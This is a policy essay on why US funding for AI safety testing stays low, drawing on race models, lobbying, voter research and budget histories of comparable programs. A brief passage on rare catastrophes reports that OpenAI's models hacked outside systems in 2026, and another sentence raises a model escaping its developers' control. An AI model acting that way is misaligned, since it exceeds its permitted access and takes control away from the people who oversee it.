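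European leaders worry about falling behind the United States as well as China. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the Paris summit that the AI race was far from over and announced a plan to raise €200 billion to invest in AI. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that in the first half of 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for AI, and Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in applying the EU's AI Act. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's statement and kept delaying its own AI legislation. Chatham House, a British research institute, describes Britain as explicitly putting innovation ahead of regulation to keep its place in the world economy.

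### How a race makes everyone less careful

A race to build AI can lead to disaster even if every competitor wants to avoid disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how with a simple model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of capability, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

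Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows anybody's capability, even its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so it gains about εse/μ. But if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n, it is now more likely to cause a disaster, and this costs it about ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which gives

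s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both mean less safety. Safety rises with μ, because precautions matter less to who wins when capabilities differ widely.

The next table uses the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* to work out the chance of disaster when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
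|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous in every row. A government center that publishes comparisons of American and Chinese AI models supplies this sort of knowledge, so the race model gives a reason to be wary of such a center. But the race model leaves out that testers also learn how dangerous a system is and how to fix it.

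When every team's capability is known, the leading team's safety in the model equals its lead divided by enmity, up to complete safety. A team that is barely ahead therefore takes almost no precautions, while one far ahead can take many. Trump says that the United States leads China "by a lot". If he is right, that lead would allow the country to be careful, according to the model. Bessent might answer that the lead is worth keeping because it could shrink, which is a reason to watch the lead but doesn't justify spending nothing on safety.

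Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more companies join, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. Suppose a company thinks its rivals have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe whatever it does. Joining the race raises the chance to 21 percent but lets the company compete for an enormous prize. It might well join, even if it would prefer that nobody raced.

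This could explain why executives who warn about AI keep building it, and why some of them want rules that bind everybody. Bueno de Mesquita thinks companies may support common rules because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. The model also partly supports the case for public spending. When there are few companies, giving each more resources can reduce the risk, because they put some of the extra into safety. A cautious government project could also help by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private competitors to take more care.

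*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also supports this view with an experiment. Players took more risks when they fell behind, and a rival's last choice strongly predicted whether a player chose unsafe development next. Governments have advisers, voters and more time to decide than the players had, so the effect may not be the same size for them. But competition can also slow companies down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a company may wait for its rivals to release AI first and learn from what goes wrong.

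### Promotion and safety budgets

If governments fear falling behind, we would expect them to spend heavily on promoting AI. AI is the biggest single area of investment for UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's largest public funder of research, which has committed £1.6 billion to it from 2026 to 2030. That is nearly seven times the £240 million that UK AISI, the government's safety institute, will receive over the same four years.

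Some of UKRI's £1.6 billion may pay for safety research, since "championing responsible and trustworthy AI" is one of its six priorities for the money. But the figure leaves out what UKRI spends on AI through its general research budget.

The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* cites cancer screening, clean energy, better public services and high-paying jobs as reasons for the spending. The officials it quotes want Britain to lead the world in some areas of AI, but none mentions a rival country. A government that hoped only for growth would probably spend much the same way, so the British figures are weak evidence of a fear of falling behind.

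The American pledge of $5 billion for AI in science is easier to connect with rivalry, because it is part of the Genesis Mission, a White House program to promote American dominance in AI. Kovac reports that the money will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies. Total research funding is set to fall, so other research will have to be cut. Safety research could lose money even if nobody opposes it. But raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to $100 million would take less than 2 percent of the $5 billion, so a shortage of money can't be the main obstacle.

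### The industry's money

AI companies have strong reasons to resist delay. Kratsios said in February that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. According to *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), Goldman Sachs expects more than $7 trillion of spending on AI over five years, and companies will have to outpace competitors to profit from it.

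The industry's spending on AI lobbying is hard to measure. American companies must disclose what they spend on federal lobbying, but they report one total for all subjects. In 2024 Meta reported about $24 million, much of it on matters such as privacy and children's safety. OpenAI reported about $1.8 million, up from $260,000 the year before. These figures predate the political fights of 2026 and leave out state lobbying and lobbying by trade associations.

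A small company with political connections can also have influence. In 2022 France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. By late 2023 it was working with Germany and Italy to prevent binding rules on them. In between, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. Co-founder Cédric O, a former digital minister and a founding member of President Macron's party, warned that the act "could kill Mistral". Kraus thinks this helps to explain the reversal. But Macron had supported start-ups since 2017, so he may have needed little persuading.

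Campaign spending is easier to trace. In the 2026 elections, much of it went through super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. An OpenAI executive and investors in the company provided much of the money for Leading the Future, which opposes most state regulation of AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which supports regulation. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes figures from Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state bill to regulate AI. He lost the Democratic primary in June.

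The groups were more careful in the general election, and Sledge reports that a backlash from both parties caused the change. By October 26 Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash. Only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general election races. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans the groups backed lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

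Much of the advertising funded by AI super PACs seems to have been meant to win allies in office, whatever their politics. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA", while another called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior".

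The groups spent more than twice CAISI's annual ceiling on the Bores race alone, and other legislators may have noticed what happened to him. But the groups targeted Bores because he tried to regulate AI companies, and no candidate seems to have become a target for wanting to fund a testing center. The losses in November also suggest that the industry can't simply buy the Congress it wants.

### Whether testing slows anybody down

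Fear of delay explains resistance to binding rules much better than it explains a $10 million budget. A rule that makes companies wait for approval could delay them by months. A research grant doesn't delay them at all, and a test can run while a company is still preparing a model for release. Armstrong and colleagues get their result by assuming that every precaution slows a team down, but only some do.

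*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies, or labs, racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, making its models more capable, and safety research, so it can do more safety research by serving fewer customers, without slowing its progress. In the main scenario, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, that chance would fall to about 54 percent, even with the labs still racing.

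A common limit on the share of computing power that labs put into capability research would do far more, stretching the period to 69 months and cutting the chance of catastrophe to about 6 percent. Gan takes the 75 percent from another group's worked example, so these numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. They do show why the two sides distrust each other, since someone who accepts the danger has good reason to want more safety research but even better reason to want a slowdown.

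AI companies have asked for more public testing, as Altman did in June when he sought more money for CAISI. According to MacKenzie, AI companies also signed a letter seeking more money for NIST before Congress settled the fiscal 2026 budget. Companies may support voluntary testing because they hope it will prevent something stricter. Even so, they were lobbying for a larger AI safety budget, the opposite of what the industry-influence explanation predicts.

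The White House also wanted to increase the budget. Kratsios told the House in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reports, and the administration's request for fiscal 2027 would more than double CAISI's funding. His speech in New Delhi suggests a competitive reason to pay for such work. He named a lack of trust as one of the two main obstacles to AI use in America, and announced a program to set standards for AI agents, partly to give the public confidence in them. Mast's six days are also an argument for testing, because testing is needed to find the security holes.

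Still, officials think some testing causes delay. Less than two weeks before Trump signed his order on early access to models, he postponed a similar one, telling reporters that he would not risk America's lead, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks. Sharing was voluntary, but a company that waits up to thirty days for government testers may lose some of its lead over a rival. The objection is to the wait, though, which more money for testers would shorten.

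### Whether opponents fear what testing leads to

People who want to prevent regulation might oppose a testing center's budget for political reasons, even if testing itself slowed nobody down. A capable agency makes later regulation easier, because Congress can hardly require a government test that no agency can carry out. And once a government test finds a model dangerous, officials come under pressure to act.

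Some officials see AI safety as a route to government control. In New Delhi, Kratsios said that "risk-focused obsessions", such as those about climate or equity, become excuses for "bureaucratic management and centralization". In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, accused an AI policy group of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with censorship under President Biden. Kraus suggests that the Trump administration may distrust all talk of AI risk because some of it touches on subjects such as misinformation and diversity.

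But neither man argued against funding CAISI, and Kratsios asked for more money for it five months after his speech. Republicans on the House Science Committee joined Democrats in a unanimous vote to put the center into law, which they would be unlikely to do if they feared what it might become. There is no clear case of a member of Congress opposing its appropriation because testing would lead to regulation. However, members rarely have to explain a flat budget line, so their silence is only modest evidence that nobody thinks this way.

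Opponents of regulation can also control the center without cutting its budget. They can change its mission or, if they worry about what its testers will find, limit who sees the results. When the Commerce Department renamed the center in 2025, it gave it the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A year later, the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models.

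The timing also counts against this explanation. Congress first gave the center $10 million for fiscal 2024, when the Biden administration was urging other countries to set up their own safety institutes. The Trump administration's fear of losing to China may have helped keep funding at that level for fiscal 2026, but it can't explain why Congress initially set it so low.

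## The view that voters do not ask for prevention

Even if few people in Washington oppose a larger AI safety budget, politicians may have little reason to fight for one, because voters won't reward them for it. When prevention works, voters don't notice, because no disaster happens. House members also face re-election every two years, while a testing program that starts today might prevent a disaster in ten years, when any credit would go to the successors of the members who funded it.

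People can also agree with a policy without basing their vote on it. Salience is how much weight people give an issue when they vote or lobby, whichever side they take. Someone who tells a pollster that the government should test AI models may still choose a candidate because of grocery prices, in which case a politician loses nothing by ignoring that person's view of AI. Weak demand could therefore explain the small budget even if nearly everyone favors AI safety.

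### Votes for relief and votes for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested how voters respond to federal spending on natural disasters. They checked whether the president's party gained votes in counties where spending had risen, using data from about 3,100 counties and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county, they added up three years of spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood control. They controlled for disaster damage, the party's previous vote, lasting differences between counties and national swings.

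| | Relief | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| Average federal spending per year, 1985–2004 | $3.05 billion | $195 million |
| Votes gained when spending rises from $1 to $10 per person | 0.77 percentage points | No detectable gain |
| Future damage avoided per dollar | No detectable reduction | About $15 |

The president's party gained roughly one vote for every $27,000 of relief. The effect of preparedness spending was at most about 15 percent as large, based on the upper end of its 95 percent confidence interval.

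Healy and Malhotra estimated the value of a dollar of preparedness from later damage in the same counties. Spending 1 percent more over two election cycles cut damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 percent. That 1 percent cost $6.7 million and prevented $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 for each dollar. Because levees and similar projects last longer than one cycle, Healy and Malhotra added the later savings, discounted at 4 percent a year and reduced by another 6 percent a year for wear, which brought the total to about $15. The estimate is rough, since the margin of error for the first cycle's saving runs from about $1.60 to $13. The next dollar would also probably prevent less damage than the average one, because governments tend to do the most urgent projects first.

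The usual explanation that voters are impatient doesn't fit these results well. Voters ignored even preparedness projects that began and ended within a single presidential term, for which the president could easily have claimed credit. They also rewarded relief about equally whether it came in the year before the election or over the previous three years.

Relief spending won votes when it went directly to recipients such as farmers and families, but not when it served a whole community, such as by clearing debris. Voters may therefore have been rewarding direct payments, whatever they thought of prevention. Almost all preparedness money paid for shared projects, so the data can't show whether voters would reward prevention spending that went directly to them. AI testing doesn't send voters checks either, so the lack of electoral reward for it fits the constituency explanation as well as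 the idea that voters undervalue prevention.

Preparedness spending was also less than a dollar per American per year, so few voters could have noticed it. CAISI's ceiling is about three cents per American. Even if voters rewarded AI testing as generously as disaster relief, $10 million would win about 370 votes nationwide. But no politician is likely to lose votes by increasing so small a budget. Weak demand can explain why members of Congress feel no pressure to increase it, but not why they would resist an increase.

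### How sensible voters can get too little prevention

Healy and Malhotra called voters short-sighted because they seemed unwilling to pay for disaster prevention. In *Preventing Prevention* (2019), Gailmard and Patty show mathematically that voters could get too little prevention even if they made no mistakes. In their model, a politician might back a prevention program to protect the public or to profit from it, and voters can't easily tell which.

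A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that 20 of every 100 politicians are corrupt and start prevention programs in order to steal from them. Of the 80 honest ones, only 8 start a program. A program's sponsor then has a 71 percent chance (20 out of 28) of being corrupt, compared with 20 percent for a random challenger, so a voter who sees a program sensibly removes its sponsor. Honest politicians foresee this and avoid prevention, as do corrupt ones who want to keep their jobs.

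In Gailmard and Patty's model, voters can re-elect incumbents at very high rates while knowing for certain that those incumbents spend too little on prevention. The voters would punish an incumbent who spent more, even though they would benefit from the spending.

A small testing center offers little to steal, but voters might be suspicious for other reasons. Some of Trump's allies already call warnings about AI self-serving. Voters who can't tell whether a warning is sincere or a company's attempt to hold back its competitors might distrust any politician who acts on it. The model shows only that such distrust could keep prevention spending low, and surveys about natural disasters suggest that the distrust is weaker in practice.

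### Evidence that voters want prevention

Healy and Malhotra inferred voters' preferences from how they voted, but Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) asked people directly in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023, using non-random online samples weighted to resemble the population. In 2021, 69 percent put preventing natural and public health disasters ahead of relief, while 20 percent put relief first. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Respondents didn't find the risk of corruption an especially good reason to prefer relief.

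Gilens and colleagues also asked how likely people were to vote for an imaginary governor who had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for prevention or relief. Paying for prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as paying for relief. It raised the share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

Voters have also tended to support disaster preparedness in actual elections. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put 11 measures devoted to it on general election ballots. Voters passed 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of all measures that legislatures put on the ballot over a similar period.

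These results may differ so much from the county data because Gilens and colleagues told respondents what the governor had done, whereas few real voters know what the federal government spends on flood control in their county. After a storm, reporters cover rescues and relief checks but rarely mention a levee that held. If this explanation is right, voters would reward prevention that they knew about.

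Both research teams discuss the same California measure, a $4.1 billion bond for flood control that passed in 2006 with 64 percent of the vote. Gilens and colleagues use it to show that people vote as they tell pollsters they will, since about 60 percent of likely voters with an opinion had backed it beforehand. Healy and Malhotra emphasize that experts had warned about the levees well before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, but the state took large-scale action only afterward. The measure's supporters cited Katrina in their ballot argument. The two readings are compatible, because voters may be willing to pay for prevention even if it takes a disaster to get the question onto the ballot.

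Public concern after a disaster can also fade quickly. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The second question was narrower, which explains part of the drop but probably not all of it.

Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Gilens and colleagues cite a study by Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor in which respondents, on average, wanted their states to spend about six times as much on preparedness. State legislators believed their constituents cared more about relief.

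Gilens and colleagues conclude that institutions are the obstacle, partly because legislators listen more to small, vocal groups than to the public as a whole. They also found high public support for both disaster prevention and defense, which receive very different sums, so public approval alone evidently doesn't determine a budget. But their surveys concerned weather and disease, which Americans have experienced, and people might be less willing to pay to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened.

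### Dangers too rare to learn from

*The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) considers very rare catastrophes. The title plays on the "tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin something they share. For example, each fishing boat gains by catching more, until no fish are left. Fishing communities sometimes avoid this by agreeing on limits when they see their catches shrink. People have no such chance to learn from a very rare catastrophe, and they may not survive the first one.

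Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, gives several reasons why societies neglect these risks. People have no past examples to make the danger vivid. Their concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of possible deaths, so a billion deaths may worry them little more than a million. The law also does little to deter companies, because a catastrophe might leave no court to order them to pay.

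Wiener argues that the inability to learn from experience is a better reason for precaution than uncertainty. If a danger is uncertain but mistakes are survivable, a society can experiment and correct its mistakes as it goes. He doesn't conclude that every precaution is worthwhile, because a measure against one catastrophe could make another more likely.

The public usually worries more than experts do about vivid, familiar dangers, but Wiener expects experts to worry more about the rarest catastrophes. Politicians who listen to experts would then have few voters behind them. But the public may get more warning of an AI catastrophe than of an asteroid strike or a supervolcano. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's models hacked outside systems, and people could see a failure of control without suffering a catastrophe.

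### What Americans tell pollsters about AI

Americans support AI safety by large margins when pollsters ask about it in general terms. In a Gallup survey of about 3,100 adults in the spring of 2025, 80 percent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent chose the alternative, faster development with fewer rules. The question combined safety with data security, which many people may have cared about more. It was also about rules, not spending, so it doesn't show how many people would pay for testing.

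Fear of catastrophe is less common than worry about jobs or energy use, but it is not rare. In mid-2025, 43 percent of Americans told the polling firm YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults in August 2025, 71 percent worried about AI putting too many people out of work permanently, and 61 percent worried about the energy it uses. These polls predate the incidents and warnings of 2026, so concern about catastrophe may have risen since. Respondents can also easily say they are "somewhat concerned", because that answer commits them to nothing.

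By 2026 many people had opinions about AI that neither party represented. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on policies to deal with AI, based on a sample of 3,554 people (Butler, 2026, *Economic issues are driving voter choice in 2026 midterms*). In September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which 42 percent of voters trusted Republicans more to handle AI and 40 percent trusted Democrats more, a gap within the margin of error.

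The polls seem to conflict, since more than four-fifths of voters picked a party in September, but the questions differed. A voter can dislike both parties' AI policies and still trust one party a little more. The answers to either question also don't show whether people wanted more safety or faster development. The Republican lead is therefore weak evidence that voters support Trump's opposition to slowing AI.

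Voters placed AI well below their top priorities. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the war with Iran led Gallup's October poll. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84 percent of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. In a survey of 1,119 adults, 85 percent cited the economy, 84 percent living costs and 64 percent the war (EconoTimes, *October Poll Finds Economy and Living Costs Nearly Tied for U.S. Midterms*, 2026). Respondents to an AP-NORC survey put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026).

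Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that in April only 6 percent of senior congressional staff put AI or data centers among the three issues that would matter most to voters in November, while 93 percent chose inflation and the cost of living. These staff members advise the people who write the budget. They may have underestimated concern about AI, much as state legislators seem to underestimate support for preparedness, but the October polls suggest they were right that it would rank low among voters' priorities.

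### Fear of catastrophe and more familiar worries

Someone who is worried about AI may have no interest in an AI safety budget. A parent may want chatbots to stop giving children dangerous advice, a translator may want help finding new work, and someone with a rising electricity bill may want data centers to pay more for power. Governments could satisfy all of them without testing whether any AI model can help make a biological weapon.

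Opposition to data centers shows how strong these more familiar worries can be. EconoTimes reports a poll in which 72 percent opposed having an AI data center in their community. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) describes another, by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute, which found that Americans had grown more concerned over the past year about AI's effects on the environment. Neighbors can see a data center and a local board can reject it, but nobody has comparable power over a model that might escape its developers' control.

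Campaigners who want broad support for action on AI also have good reason to talk about the familiar harms, because these did better than existential risk in the message test *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. But a politician can win votes by promising to protect children from chatbots without committing to fund research on controlling advanced AI.

### AI in the November 2026 midterms

AI became a prominent campaign issue, but it did not clearly divide the parties. Rothschild wrote in September that Trump wanted to develop the technology at full speed, while other Republicans took more nuanced positions. Democrats stressed that the issue was urgent but had no common plan, and both parties were struggling with the unpopularity of data centers. Republicans had a small lead on AI overall, but they led by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 points among those under 30.

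Voters who wanted more AI safety testing would have struggled to show that through their choice of party. Some candidates differed sharply on regulation, but CAISI's funding was a deciding issue in hardly any race.

The results are also a poor guide to what voters thought about AI. Most of the Republicans whom AI-funded groups backed in the general election lost, but many of them could have lost because of opposition to Trump, whatever voters thought of AI. According to Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 midterms approach economy is front and center* (2026), 42 percent of registered voters said in July that they thought of their vote as a vote against Trump, and 22 percent as a vote for him. AI was not voters' first priority for the new Congress either. Associated Press' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (2026) reports that this was true of supporters of both parties.

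### What worried voters are likely to demand

If concern about AI keeps rising, voters will probably demand restrictions before they demand spending. A legislator who blocks a data center or bars children from using certain chatbots can claim credit the same day. A law that lets victims sue AI companies costs the government little, since the companies pay the damages. Because these measures give politicians less public money to misuse, Gailmard and Patty's argument implies that voters can trust such measures more easily. But they may do little to prevent a catastrophe, since a data center blocked in one town can move to another, and lawsuits are the weakest deterrent against the largest disasters.

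Some restrictions would still require public money. If voters persuaded Congress to ban the release of models that fail a safety test, somebody would have to design and run the test. Public pressure could then raise CAISI's budget even if most voters had never heard of the center.

A frightening AI incident could bring money more directly. After Katrina, Congress reorganized FEMA and provided $3.6 billion for levees and other flood control. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it spent heavily on airport security. Both examples suggest that the money would go mainly to preventing a repeat of the same incident. If criminals used AI to shut down a power grid, Congress would probably pay to protect power grids and might do much less about other dangers from AI.

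Governments can also make prevention easier for voters to see. In the late 1990s, FEMA's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and residents in preparing for disasters. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the change in vote share for the Democrats, who held the presidency, was 1.9 percentage points more favorable in the counties involved than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this result only suggestive, because the chosen communities may have differed in other ways. CAISI's work, by contrast, has become even harder for voters to see since publication of its assessments stopped.

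## Whether other dangers without an enemy get funded

Spending on other dangers can help show which explanation for the small AI safety budget is right. Asteroids, the year-2000 computer problem and natural pandemics have no human adversary behind them, and the US government has spent very different sums guarding against them. Friedman asked Americans what they wanted the government to spend money on, while these cases show what it actually funded.

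### Asteroid defense

In 2005 Congress told NASA to find, by 2020, at least 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids and comets 140 meters or more across, but provided no money for the search. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) reports that for about five years NASA spent less than $4 million a year on it, which was less than its headquarters staff spent on travel. NASA had a legal duty, a numerical target and a deadline, none of which CAISI has, yet NASA's search budget was smaller than CAISI's budget is now.

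The budget then grew quickly. In the table below, the figures up to 2019 come from Dreier and the later ones from NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025).

| Fiscal year | Asteroid defense budget | Main development |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $3.7 million | Telescope searches from the ground |
| 2012 | $20.4 million | Plans to send astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2014 | $40.5 million | Plans to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon |
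| 2019 | About $150 million | A spacecraft to test deflection |
| 2024 | $296.7 million | A space telescope to search for asteroids |
| 2028 (planned) | $81.0 million | The telescope in operation |

Casey Dreier directs space policy at the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration. He argues that the scientific case for searching for asteroids hardly changed between 2005 and 2019, so the reason the search budget grew must be political. In 2010 the White House canceled a program to return astronauts to the Moon and decided to send them to an asteroid instead. It also requested a fivefold increase in the search budget, arguing partly that the search would find asteroids for astronauts to visit. The next big request, for fiscal 2014, came with a plan to move an asteroid, which required NASA to find a suitable one first.

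The meteor explosion over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013 may have made the 2014 increase easier to pass, but it can't have prompted the request. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), the 18-meter meteor blew up with the force of 30 atomic bombs and injured more than 1,000 people. Dreier points out that the White House had settled on $40 million before the explosion, though Congress approved the money afterward.

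A report from the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, may also have contributed to the 2010 increase. Published early that year, it showed how bigger budgets would improve the search. That fits the view that governments fund work once somebody can say what the money would buy. The report and the astronaut plans came out within months of each other, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered more.

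NASA created its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016, two years after its inspector general found a single executive managing a loose collection of projects. In May 2025 the office still had only one full-time civil servant, although its budget had grown roughly sixfold since 2016. A weak office can evidently get a lot of money if stronger organizations want what the money buys.

One of those organizations was the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which managed the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART). Congress funded DART in fiscal 2017 and 2018, before NASA formally proposed it. The laboratory was finishing a solar probe and had no other planetary mission to manage, which Dreier thinks probably explains Congress's sudden interest. In September 2022 the DART spacecraft crashed into a small asteroid called Dimorphos and changed its orbit. Nobody had deflected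 an asteroid before, so Congress had paid for DART without knowing whether the method would work.

The search telescope, NEO Surveyor, was harder to fund. Within NASA it competed with missions to other planets, which many scientists thought more valuable. NASA expected the project to need $174.2 million in fiscal 2023 but gave it $90 million. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General, funding constraints raised the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and delayed the launch from 2026 to 2028. By April 2025, five years after Congress's deadline, astronomers had found only about 45 percent of the large objects.

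Even so, the telescope has survived severe pressure on NASA's budget. For fiscal 2026 the administration wanted to cut NASA's science budget by almost half while giving asteroid defense $304.2 million, slightly more than it had in 2024. *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* (Dreier, 2026) reports that the administration proposed a similar cut to science for fiscal 2027 and again spared the telescope. The House bill provides $283.7 million for it, according to *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (Villafranca, 2026), and NASA was still building it in October (NASA, 2026). But the administration also spared two other expensive missions close to launch, one of them to a moon of Saturn, so it may have been reluctant to abandon nearly finished spacecraft whatever their purpose.

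The permanent part of the budget is much smaller than the peak. Spending on the NEO Surveyor telescope made up $255.7 million of the 2024 total, leaving $41 million for everything else, about what the whole program received ten years earlier. NASA expected the total to fall from $346.3 million in 2027 to $81 million in 2028, after the telescope's launch, which is still eight times CAISI's ceiling. A program to address a danger with no enemy can therefore keep a budget of tens of millions of dollars for more than a decade, and can briefly get hundreds of millions while it builds something like a telescope.

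### The year-2000 computer problem

Programmers once saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would have read the year 2000 as 1900. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999), testimony by the head of Congress's audit office, warned of failures in national defense, benefit payments and air traffic control. Federal agencies spent about $72 million on repairs in fiscal 1996, $830 million in 1997 and more than $2.7 billion in 1998. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, put the total at $8.5 billion. That was about $30 per American, nearly all of it spent before any serious failure had occurred.

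Congress paid for the Year 2000 computer repairs although nobody knew what they would cost. At the first congressional hearing, in April 1996, the estimate for the federal government was $30 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Year 2000 Problem*. Agencies' own estimates kept rising, from $2.3 billion in February 1997 to $8.7 billion in May 1999. In the autumn of 1998, while those estimates were still rising, Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency money. The White House budget office released it in stages as agencies explained what they needed, and about a fifth remained unallocated the following May. Congress could handle uncertainty about CAISI's budget the same way, by setting aside a larger sum and releasing it as the center shows it can use the money.

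The Y2K problem was easier to fund than AI safety. Everyone knew when the failures would start, so officials couldn't leave the repairs to their successors. The remedy was also clear. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, a Commerce Department report, calls the problem "a technological error that can be tested and corrected". An agency could list its computers, fix them and check that they worked, and a House subcommittee graded its progress in regular report cards.

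The spending also mostly protected the organization that paid for it. The Defense Department, the Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services accounted for more than three-quarters of the estimated federal cost because they had many computers of their own to repair. Those repairs were hardly a public good. Companies also had an incentive to protect their own systems. Total American spending was about $100 billion, or $365 per citizen, according to Government Executive's *Y2K costs government, businesses $100 billion* (1999). More than nine-tenths of it came from outside the federal government. Officials left companies responsible for their own repairs because a promise of public help might have made the companies careless.

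It is still unclear whether all this spending was necessary. Hundreds of computers malfunctioned in January 2000, but none caused serious disruption. Countries that had prepared less also had fewer problems than experts predicted. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged the American spending justified, though its members had championed the effort. They suggested that other countries had done more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than anyone realized, and had learned from countries that started earlier. But part of the danger was much smaller than it had looked when Congress voted the money. Tests in late 1999 showed that about 0.001 percent of the chips built into machinery would fail, far below the earlier forecast of 2 to 3 percent.

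The Senate committee on the year-2000 problem finished its work and disbanded at the end of February 2000, when most of the spending was also over. The episode shows that Congress will pay billions to prevent a disaster that nobody intends and nobody has yet experienced, but not whether it would keep funding such an effort for decades.

### Pandemic preparedness after COVID-19

In September 2021, while COVID-19 was killing more than a thousand Americans a day, the White House published a plan to prepare for the next pandemic, an effort officials compared to the Apollo program. It would have cost $65.3 billion over seven to ten years. The largest share, $24.2 billion, was for vaccines, and one aim was to have a vaccine designed, tested and reviewed within 100 days of identifying a new threat.

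They hoped to get a first installment of at least $15 billion from a large spending bill that Democrats were trying to pass without Republican votes. The House approved a smaller sum in November, but the Senate never passed the bill, and the law that replaced it in August 2022 left out the plan. In March 2022, President Biden requested even more, $88.2 billion over five years, but Congress didn't enact that either. That month, congressional leaders also removed $15.6 billion for the continuing fight against COVID-19 from another bill after a dispute over how to pay for it.

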